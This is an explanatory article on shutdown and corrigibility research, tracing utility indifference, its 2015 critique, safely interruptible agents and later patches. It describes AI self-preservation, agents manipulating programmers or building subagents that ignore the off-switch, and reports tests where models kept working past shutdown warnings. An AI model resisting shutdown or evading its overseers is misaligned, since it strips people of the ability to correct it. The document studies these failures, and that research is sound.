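# Alignment schemes whose authors conceded they were broken

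## What it means for an author to concede that a scheme is broken

An alignment scheme is a proposed design or training method meant to make an AI system safe, together with a claim about what it achieves. Authors have seldom conceded outright that their own scheme is broken. When they did, they usually gave up a formula or a hope but kept the wider programme. The clearest cases are utility indifference, debate, and Corrigibility as Singular Target, and in each an author of the scheme helped find the flaw. Utility indifference adjusts an agent's goals so that it expects the same value whether or not someone switches it off. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges. Corrigibility as Singular Target is a proposal to make acceptance of human correction an AI system's only goal. Most of this work stems from two problems, which are getting a capable agent to accept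 shutdown and judging work too complex for a human to check.

### Why an agent would resist shutdown

Much of the theory of shutdown treats an AI system as an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a fair coin toss worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent would choose it over a certain 4 but not over a certain 6.

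Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, made the case for resistance with a chess robot. If its goal is to play good chess, and it plays none while off, it should try to stay on. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of good games it plays. It will play 10 more if it keeps running and none if its operators press the off-button, which they will do with probability one half, so leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5. A better choice is to spend one game's worth of time disabling the button and play the other 9 for certain. For a press probability *p*, leaving the button alone yields 10(1 − *p*), so disabling it is better whenever *p* is above one in ten, and the threshold is lower if disabling it takes less time. The argument doesn't depend on the robot fearing death. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart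 Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

Omohundro's argument is very general, though he exempts what he calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent with almost any utility function can score higher by that function if it keeps operating, and so has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. It has a similar incentive to resist attempts to change its goals, because it rates the change by the goals it has now, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it different ones.

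Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They add that it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and that it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Any subagent it builds (a program or machine that then acts on its own) must be corrigible too. The shutdown problem, a small part of this, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

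The last clause is there because the obvious remedy can reward shutdown too much. If the programmers make a button press worth 12 games to the chess robot, the robot does better switched off than on. If it can't reach the button, it then has a reason to alarm people until somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues thought penalties for tampering were no better, because an agent that still gains by deceiving people has a reason to search for deceptions that the penalty doesn't cover. They thought it unwise to build a system that runs such a search at all.

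In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley stated the default incentive to manipulate a shutdown button as a theorem, which Thorstad restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Under those assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably act to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably act to cause it. Only an agent with no preference either way might leave the button alone. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI agents, uses Thornley's results to describe a tradeoff in which discrimination among options and patience over time make an agent useful but can each strengthen its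 incentive to manipulate the button.

Thorstad disputes how widely the proof applies, not the proof itself. Real agents may have many goals, and staying on can serve one of them while defeating another, such as respect for human wishes. Thornley's agent has also not been asked to stop. Such a request is evidence that carrying on may do harm, so an agent that gives weight to harm may then prefer to stop. Thorstad argues that predicting resistance to shutdown in a catastrophe requires a further assumption, that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or barely cares about them.

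Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They showed that, for a sufficiently patient agent in an unfamiliar situation, one can turn a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and both fit the training equally well. If every reward function consistent with training is equally likely, the agent then seems likely to resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise from experience, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

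These are fair criticisms of forecasts about particular systems. They apply less to the design problem, because a shutdown button is meant for cases where the programmers got the goals wrong. In 2015, Soares and colleagues gave the crude example of an agent whose goal is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It will learn from people whether opiates or stimulants work better, but will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging them.

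Tests on real models give the default incentive some support, but less than one might expect from the theory. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still managed to answer further questions between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down removed the resistance entirely, which suggests that unclear instructions explain much of it.

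Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to remove that ambiguity by inserting shutdown requests into recorded sessions of software agents and giving each model a way to check the operator's signature. They counted an agent as non-compliant if it deferred, refused or kept working, all of which fall well short of disabling a button. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on sessions recorded from working developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some agents confirmed the signature and carried on anyway. Depending on the setting, between 12% and 26% of the non-compliant replies put the task ahead of the request, which is the chess robot's reason, but Biyani and colleagues caution that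 stated reasons do not establish motives.

In separate runs without the signature check, some models also obeyed fake shutdown orders that the experimenters had planted in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32.

### Judging work that people cannot check

Much of AI training relies on people who rate a system's outputs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that this approach can fail if a task is too complicated for a human to judge directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so automatic checks cannot always replace the judge. Researchers call the problem scalable oversight, and try to solve it by reducing a hard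 judgement to easier ones that people make reliably.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to show what can go wrong. An AI system guards a diamond by operating the vault's machinery, and it chooses a sequence of actions by predicting what the security camera will show afterwards. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people rate the predicted video instead. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look as reassuring on video as one that keeps the diamond safe, so it can be rated just as highly. Extra cameras may help for a while, but a sufficiently sophisticated system could find plans that fool those too.

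Safety research itself may run into the same difficulty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the possibility that the case for trusting a superintelligent system will rest on arguments humans cannot follow, so nobody could find the errors in them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such oversight protocols in production. So for now, as far as anyone has documented, a flaw in debate affects research plans rather than working products.

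### Breaks, concessions, patches and scope conditions

To break a scheme is to show that it does not do what its author claimed, so what it takes to break one depends on the claim. In their report, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker constructs a case where it fails. For the vault, the builder proposes training the system to answer questions about scenes simple enough for people to understand, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about harder scenes. The breaker describes a system that has learned to answer as a human watching the video would. This system gives the same answers as an honest one on simple scenes, so the training data cannot distinguish them, but on hard scenes it repeats the mistake a human would make.

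ARC wants strategies that work in the worst case. Against such a claim, any counterexample counts, however improbable, according to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The counterexample must still be logically consistent and physically possible, but the breaker does not have to show that training would really produce the imitator. If the claim were only that a method usually works, the same counterexample would be a reason for doubt, and breaking the claim would require measurements.

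A concession is a public statement by a scheme's author that a flaw defeats all or part of the scheme's claim. Soares and colleagues, who include the inventor of utility indifference, made one when they wrote that a design built on it is "not a satisfactory solution to the shutdown problem". An undated wiki page, *utility indifference*, calls one version of the design "now believed to be flawed" and credits the argument to two of the same researchers, but this is not a concession because it only reports what people now believe. The wording of a concession also shows how much the author gives up. Soares and colleagues thought that some of the flaws "may be fixable" and that others seemed "trickier to fix".

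A patch is a change to a scheme meant to remove a flaw while keeping the scheme's purpose. A scope condition is an assumption that must hold for the author's claim to apply. For instance, the off-switch game is a model in which a robot accepts shutdown because it is trying to maximise a human's utility without knowing what that utility is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result depends on the robot already having this aim, and that giving a robot this aim is a difficult open problem. A robot with a different aim that resists shutdown does not refute the result, because the claim does not cover it. Patches and scope conditions overlap in practice, because one way to repair a theorem is to add an assumption.

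### Four outcomes, and how the cases were chosen

An author who accepts that a scheme has a flaw may withdraw the claim. This happened with utility indifference as an answer to the shutdown problem, and with a formula for power in Corrigibility as Singular Target, though its author kept the broader strategy. An author may also limit the claim to stated conditions, as with the off-switch game. Others patch the scheme, as researchers repeatedly did with impact penalties, which penalize an agent for large side effects. A team may also stop or scale down its work after poor results. Two teams lowered their assessments of their own methods after such results.

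A scheme can be subject to more than one kind of concession. Researchers working on debate conceded that they had no answer to obfuscated arguments (long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate), and later protocols relied on additional assumptions.

Later researchers can still use a claim that has been limited to stated conditions wherever those conditions hold, but they cannot build on one that has been withdrawn. Poor test results are harder to interpret, because they seldom show whether more effort or a better version of the scheme would have changed them.

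A scheme counts as a case only if the record includes either a dated public statement by its authors about the flaw or a series of patches that can be put in chronological order. Outside criticism alone does not qualify a scheme, however strong it is. Most of the strategies that ARC has tried do not qualify either. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for new ways of eliciting latent knowledge, that it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of so far. But ARC proposed those strategies to test them until they failed, so it had little to concede when they did.

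The rule excludes schemes that their authors dropped without comment, because there is no statement that can be dated. The cases therefore over-represent people who publish their own failures, which makes it less surprising that authors so often helped break their own schemes.

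## Utility indifference: a shutdown design rejected in a paper its inventor co-signed

Utility indifference is the oldest of the three clearest cases. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed it in a short 2010 report, *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of defection. A capable system would plan for this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to change the system's values so that it no longer cared whether the explosives went off, and to change nothing else about it. An indifferent system that chose to defect would probably ignore the explosives, because a plan that ignores them has fewer steps that can fail. The person could then still use the detonator.

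Armstrong needed a method that would work on a utility function too complicated for people to follow. He could not simply give destruction the same utility as successful defection, because that requires knowing how much utility the system assigns to defection, and a programmer who knew that could set it to zero instead.

### The 2010 formula

His method relies on a random event X that sits between the detonator and the explosives. If X comes out as 1, the explosives go off, and the designers make this outcome almost certain. If X comes out as 0, nothing happens. Armstrong sorts possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within one such group *E*, the worlds where X = 1 form *E*₁ and the worlds where X = 0 form *E*₀. *U*(*E*₁) and *U*(*E*₀) are the average utilities of the two, weighted by probability. The system keeps its old utility *u* everywhere except in *E*₁, where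 it uses a corrected utility *v*:

*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀)

Suppose that, after some history, survival leads to outcomes worth 10 or 6 with equal probability, so *U*(*E*₀) is 8. Destruction leads with equal probability to outcomes worth 3 or 1, perhaps because a backup copy survives in the better one, so *U*(*E*₁) is 2. The correction adds 8 − 2 = 6 to each destruction outcome, making them worth 9 and 7. Their average is now 8, the same as for survival, and the system still prefers the outcome with the backup by 2.

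Armstrong proved that the two averages match for every shared history, and that before X the system makes the same decisions whatever the probability that X will come out as 1. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), he compared this with the simpler idea of making the system believe that nobody will ever push the button. He objected that such a belief is hard to define in basic terms, and that planting a falsehood in a potential superintelligence could be dangerous. The corrected system behaves as though it held a false belief, although it doesn't hold one. Armstrong answered "Yes" when a commenter on his 2010 forum post about the idea, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, remarked that the system would act as if X were certain to come out as 0.

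He wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome probabilities stay the same however much the system learns. If X were uncertain only because the system lacked information, the system might work out beforehand that X = 0 was impossible. The formula would then require the average utility of worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero.

People can't sort all possible worlds into groups by hand, and Armstrong thought it potentially dangerous to leave that job to the AI. But he proved that the averages also match for coarser groups, so programmers with a rough, readable version of the utility function could check that the correction was still in place.

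Armstrong was less confident about systems that redesign themselves. Applying the correction a second time changes nothing, and he thought it evident that a corrected system would normally replace its utility function only with another corrected one, but he added that this was "not automatically true". The system might raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens, which the correction doesn't affect. Indifference also gives the system no reason to protect the button. In 2015 he wrote that the system might dismantle the button for raw materials, so designers would need other measures to protect it.

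### A lottery trick that failed

One commenter on the 2010 post suspected that the whole scheme was broken. The commenter imagined being indifferent to death and playing a lottery that pays 99 with a probability of 1% and otherwise costs 1. The ticket is worth nothing on average, since 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. But suppose the player commits to suicide after a loss. The player then survives only with a winning ticket, so survival is worth 99. If indifference makes death worth as much as survival, the plan is worth 99 whether the ticket wins or loses.

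Armstrong replied that his correction compares only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time the signal reaches X, the ticket has already lost. The correction therefore makes death worth as much as surviving with a losing ticket, which is −1. If the ticket wins, nobody sends a signal and the correction never applies. The plan is then worth 0, the same as the ticket alone. Armstrong thought the trick could work only for someone able to manipulate quantum probabilities, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

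So besides keeping the arithmetic simple, the random event came between the button and the correction, where the agent could not tamper with it. The version that Armstrong and his co-authors examined five years later did not include the event.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

Armstrong wrote the 2015 paper with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. They reduce the shutdown problem to three steps. First, the agent takes an action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

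The programmers have two utility functions. One, *N*, is their first attempt at stating what they want the agent to do in normal operation, and it may contain mistakes. The other, *S*, rewards a safe shutdown. The task is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
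4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *N*.

The simplest combination uses *N* if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, the programmers will press with probability 0.5, and the reward is *c*. If the agent doesn't interfere, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*. It could instead talk the programmers out of pressing, which lowers the probability to 0.1 but reduces the value of normal operation to 9. It then expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, which is better than not interfering whenever *c* is below 7.75. With the same reduction, it could alarm them until the probability reaches 0.9. It then expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*, which is better than not interfering whenever *c* is above 10.25.

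Soares and colleagues prove in general that for any action that sacrifices utility to make a press less likely, some reward is low enough to make the action worthwhile. If the action makes a press more likely, some reward is high enough. In the example, a reward between 7.75 and 10.25 avoids both problems, but the range shrinks as manipulation sacrifices less utility. When manipulation sacrifices only 0.1, the range is 9.775 to 10.025, so the programmers would have to set the reward very close to 10, the utility of normal operation.

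They could do that in a toy example. In practice they may not know the figure when they build the agent, and it will change. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. Its normal operation is now worth far more than the reward, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. An agent whose prospects get worse has a reason to cause shutdown.

### The correction term

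The remedy is a reward that moves with the agent's prospects. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action *a*, the agent receives *S* plus a correction *f*(*a*):

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*]

The first term is the agent's expected *N* after action *a*, given that nobody presses the button. It compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. The second term is the agent's expected *S* given a press, and subtracting it removes any advantage of shutting down over carrying on.

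This does make the agent shut down on command. The agent's first action determines the value of *f*, so when it chooses its second action, *f* adds the same amount to every option and the agent picks whichever scores best on *S*.

The correction also stops the agent from sacrificing utility to influence the button, which it did under a fixed reward. After a press, it receives on average E[*S* | press; *a*] + E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*]. The shutdown terms cancel and leave E[*N* | no press; *a*], which is also its average if nobody presses. Since both branches are worth the same, the probability of a press doesn't affect the agent's expected utility. In the example, persuading the programmers and alarming them now both reduce that utility from 10 to 9, so the agent does neither. Soares and colleagues state this result as Theorem 4.

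Theorem 5 follows from it. Until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises *N* and is certain that nobody will press it. That satisfies the fifth requirement, at least on one reading. Both failures that Soares and colleagues found result from the same fact.

### Subagents that ignore the button

An agent that is sure nobody will press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely halts the machinery on command, or software that ignores the button and is very slightly quicker to write. Suppose the first is worth 100 under *N* and the second 100.01, and that machinery which keeps running after a press is a disaster, worth −1,000,000 under *S*.

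| | Obedient software | Software that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value under *N* if nobody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| Value under *S* if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction *f* | 100 | 1,000,100.01 |
| Corrected value if somebody presses | 100 | 100.01 |

The agent picks the software that ignores the button for a gain of 0.01, because the correction grows by a million to offset the disaster. Without the correction, it would pick the obedient software even if the chance of a press were one in a million, since its expected loss from the disaster would then be 1. By Theorem 6, the corrected agent makes the same choice for any gain under *N*, however small, and any loss under *S*, however large. It therefore fails the fourth requirement completely. If it were rewriting its own code, it would also give up its shutdown behaviour to avoid the slightest inconvenience.

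*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explanation of the paper, illustrates this with a casino game. A player splits $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The attendant has promised to top up the blue box until it matches the red one. A player who puts $60 in the red box gets $60 however the coin lands, so the player should put all $100 there. The red box stands for carrying on and the blue box for shutdown. The guide's other example is an AI that controls drones around the world. If landing them safely after someone presses the shutdown button requires any sacrifice beforehand, the AI won't make that sacrifice, and the drones will fall out of the sky.

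The wiki page *utility indifference* presents an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that the minus sign causes the problem. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives *S* and then loses its expected *S*. Anything that makes shutdown go worse lowers both by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The page draws from this the maxim "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

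The wiki page describes a dilemma for designs in which the agent recalculates the correction as it goes along. If the agent's present utility function does not allow for the later corrections, the agent will disapprove of its future self for using them, and so has a reason to rewrite itself. If its utility function includes the later corrections from the start, it loses nothing by sabotaging shutdown, as with the machinery. Armstrong had warned of the inconsistency in the 2010 comments. He expected a self-improving agent to get rid of such a rule, because an agent whose utility changes with each piece of news can accept a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it with nothing.

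The wiki page presents the argument as a refutation of the 2010 report, which it says "invented the crisp problem of utility indifference, but did not solve it successfully". The formula criticized there is closer to the 2015 one, since it changes depending on whether the button itself is pressed and has no random event. But the argument also applies to the 2010 formula, which subtracts *U*(*E*₁) in the same way. An agent using the 2010 formula would accept any damage to the worlds where the signal gets through in return for a small gain in the worlds where it doesn't.

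### Pressing the button when the coin lands tails

The other failure comes from the positive term in the correction, so the maxim about minus signs doesn't cover it. That term is the agent's expected *N* *given that nobody presses the button*, and the agent can raise it by arranging for the button to be pressed when luck is bad.

Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss in which, under *N*, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. If the agent only watches, the absence of a press gives no information about the coin, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent can instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin comes up tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin comes up heads, so the expected *N* given no press rises to 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The correction makes the pressed branch worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

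The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does the agent is off. The arm achieves nothing that the programmers would recognise as success under *N*. It also doesn't contradict Theorem 4, under which the agent won't accept a lower expected *N* given no press in order to change the chance of a press. The arm raises expected *N* given no press, so it isn't a loss by the agent's own measure.

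The trick gains the agent more than *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* suggests with its casino version. There, the player gets $100 on heads and nothing on tails, or a fixed $50 if anyone presses a button. Pressing only on tails averages $75, compared with $50 for never pressing. In the 2015 formula, the compensation for a press rises with the plan's expected value when the button isn't pressed, so the agent expects to do as well as if it had won every time.

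An agent like this will take wild gambles. It can arrange to shut itself down unless it gets the outcome it wants, and count the gamble as won however unlikely that outcome is. The same reasoning makes it resist shutdown. If an existing arm would press the button on heads, then an unpressed button means the coin landed tails, which is worth 0, and the agent can raise its expected utility to 5 by removing the arm. Soares and colleagues point out that the arm could be a person. If the programmers would shut the agent down after something it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to modify the programmers. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that somebody else will press it.

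This is the lottery trick from the 2010 comments, applied to a formula it can beat. Armstrong's original formula gives 5 for the coin toss with or without the arm. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the original correction compares being shut down with surviving after tails, which is worth 0. The lottery exchange had shown why this comparison was needed, but the 2015 paper doesn't mention that exchange.

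### What the 2015 paper gave up

The coin toss is the failure that Soares and colleagues thought might be fixable. The agent goes wrong because it treats the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. It could instead calculate what would happen if nobody pressed the button, however the coin landed. An arm that presses on tails has no effect on how the coin lands, so the answer would be 5 again. The team left the details to future work, and *A shutdown problem proposal* includes a later formula by Soares along these lines.

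The subagent failure looked harder to fix, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the technique. They also came to doubt their own list of requirements. An agent that strictly maximises *N* until someone presses the button can't give up any *N* to keep its subagents obedient, so the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth. Somebody would have to decide how much effort the agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour. It shouldn't do so "at all costs", because it might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

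Even with a perfect way of combining the two functions, the programmers would still have to write *S*, which Soares and colleagues thought was difficult. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby. Taking down everything it has built might require parts of the agent to stay active for days.

Soares and colleagues therefore conceded that one formula fails and, more tentatively, that a family of formulas does. They wrote that possibly no simple combination of this form would meet their requirements, but they did not prove this. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, but they did not give up on corrigibility or on the shutdown button as a toy model for studying it.

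*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* is milder, saying that the paper tested only a naive implementation of indifference and that the problems may be solvable. That seems right about the coin toss, which the original formula already handled, but it is too optimistic about subagents. An agent that is exactly indifferent to the button before it is pressed gains nothing by keeping the button working, so even a cleverer formula will have the same problem if it preserves exact indifference.

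A commenter on the wiki page objected to the approach itself. The commenter understood corrigibility as a kind of intellectual humility, in which a system allows that its own goals may be wrong. In this view, utility indifference stops a system from fighting over the switch, which is one symptom of lacking that humility, but doesn't address the cause. The commenter expected better results from a system that treats its values as uncertain, an idea that the off-switch game later made precise.

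### Armstrong's own version

Soares and colleagues end the 2015 paper's discussion of subagents by saying that Armstrong's latest version, in a forthcoming paper, "averts this particular failure mode". Its agents still act as if they had incorrect beliefs, though, and so take bad gambles.

A bet can illustrate the complaint about beliefs. Suppose the shutdown signal has a one-in-a-million chance of being blocked, and someone offers the agent a bet on a signal that hasn't yet been sent. The agent wins 10 if the signal is blocked and loses 100 if it gets through, so its expected loss is almost 100. But when the signal gets through, the correction cancels the loss and adds what the agent would have won had the signal been blocked, so the agent treats the bet as a sure gain of 10. The bet needs a signal, so the agent also has a reason to get the button pressed, which breaks the third requirement.

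The claim that his version solves the subagent problem is harder to accept, because Armstrong's own paper for the same workshop contradicts it. The paper deals with agents that learn their values while they operate. Armstrong's example is an agent that gives equal weight to two moral views, one that cake is good and one that death is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which view is correct. If it judges its future actions by its present, divided values, asking is worth 1, because half the time it will bake a cake worth 0.5 and half the time it will cause three deaths worth 1.5. Causing the three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

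For agents that are uncertain about their values, Armstrong found that this incentive would disappear if, roughly, no action the agent took could change what it expected to end up valuing, given any fact it might learn. But he did not know how to build an agent that met this condition, so he fell back on indifference and extended it from shutdown to any change of values. When the signal to change arrives, the agent adopts its new utility function, minus the value it expects from that function, plus the value it would have expected under the old one if a random event had blocked the signal. He proved that such an agent fully pursues its old values until the change and its new values afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. He wrote that the paper "poses and solves" a problem that nobody had formally addressed before.

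By that theorem, an agent choosing software in the construction example would still pick the kind that ignores the button, because before the change it cares only about its old values, and those favour the extra 0.01. Armstrong seems to have known this, since he mentions that his paper with Soares and colleagues raises some problems for indifference. A footnote says the main ones are that the agent might not be motivated to preserve the mechanism that updates its values, or might create subagents that lack it. His version does avoid the coin-toss failure, because the signal still passes through a random event, so the sentence in the joint paper may be attached to the wrong failure.

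Armstrong thought that the problems might be "resolvable with a small tweak", but did not say what the tweak was. He accepted that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain now, and called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it, though he allowed that the behaviour might still be undesirable. In the same year, he co-signed the judgement that one version of his idea did not solve the shutdown problem and published another version as a solution to a different problem. The two positions are compatible, because an agent can be neutral about having its values changed without acting to ensure that people can still change them.

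Two years later, Armstrong was more critical in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (2017). He begins by saying that corrigibility through indifference "has a few problems", and identifies one with the random event that had protected his original design. The event makes the agent indifferent between a world where people change its values and a world where they try to and fail. The second world is a strange standard because the people in it have just seen something almost impossible happen and may be panicking or trying again to shut the agent down. Armstrong would have preferred an agent indifferent between people choosing one utility function and people choosing another.

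But comparing the choices directly makes the lottery trick possible again. In his example, people are equally likely to give the agent utility function A or utility function B. The agent holds a ticket with a 0.1 probability of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can use the money to raise whichever function people chose to 1. If it loses, A stays at 0 and B at 0.5. If the agent doesn't influence the choice, it expects 0.1 if people choose A and 0.55 if they choose B, an average of 0.325. Suppose instead that the agent can make people choose A if the ticket wins and B if it loses. Then if they choose A, the ticket has won and A is worth 1. If indifference then makes B worth as much as A, the agent expects 1 whether or not the ticket wins.

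In the same post, Armstrong proposed a replacement that judges each action by what people would have chosen if the agent had done nothing. It resists the lottery trick, but he noted that the new agent also "has no particular desire to keep the mechanism" people use to set its values.

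## Attempts to repair the shutdown button since 2015

Other attempted repairs tended to share the weakness that Armstrong noted in his 2017 replacement. Most meet the second and third of the 2015 requirements, that the agent must not prevent or cause a button press. They usually either omit the fourth, that subagents must obey the button too, or assume that it is met.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

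*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studied agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, rather than agents that plan with a known utility function. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the reward was correct and asked how to stop human interventions from distorting what the agent learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

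"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. During an interruption, the agent follows a policy its designers chose, such as standing still. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again.

Whether an agent does this depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step it moves the entry for the action just taken towards

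reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula uses the value of the best next action even if the agent doesn't take it, so forcing the agent to do something else doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the value of the action the agent takes next. If operators keep forcing a Sarsa agent to take a worthless action, the estimate falls and the agent learns to avoid the places where they interrupt it.

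Orseau and Armstrong demonstrate the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with an agent that earns a reward of 0.9 per step for staying put or 1 per step for moving between two places. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying put is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + ... = 1.8, and moving is worth 2. If operators force a worthless action on at least half of the agent's visits to the second place, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay put, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still values moving at 2 and keeps moving despite the interruptions. Sarsa needs only a small change to do the same. After an interruption, the modified version updates its table with an action its own policy would have picked, rather than the one the operators forced on it.

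The proofs for both methods assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Constant interruptions could also stop the agent from exploring enough to learn its task, so the button must sometimes fail, at a rate that shrinks towards zero. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. On their schedule for that agent, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps.

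So the first requirement, shutting down on a press, and the fifth, doing the normal task well, hold only in the long run. The second and third hold because these agents never take interruptions into account. The wiki page *utility indifference* calls this "a particular kind of blindness" and suggests that a more general system would be unlikely to have it. The fourth requirement isn't met at all, because the rule for interruptions is part of the agent and the proofs assume that the agent can't modify itself. An agent that could rewrite its code, and understood what it would lose by following the rule, would have the usual reason to delete it.

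According to the wiki page, the press reported the paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem, which neither author seems to have claimed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the work more cautiously in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), as "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong left open the case of an agent that its operators switch off every night at 2am. Such an agent should leave its tasks in good order beforehand, and they thought this might require "a completely different solution".

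### Adjusting the compensation

Armstrong also kept working on compensation. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the people who arrive are under 18, and the robot can tell from their looks two times out of three. Staff check 1% of the people, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake they find. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Its expected reward per person is about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone.

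One of their remedies is an extra reward that the robot receives when it moves from the door to the bar:

*C* = (best expected reward under the old goal) − (expected reward under the new goal)

Extra wristbands raise the robot's expected drink sales and the second term by the same amount, so the robot no longer gains by handing them out. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent, like Armstrong's in 2015, switches cleanly from its old goal to its new one. Their scheme has the same structure and weakness as the 2015 correction. They acknowledge that it "isn't stable", because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting *C*.

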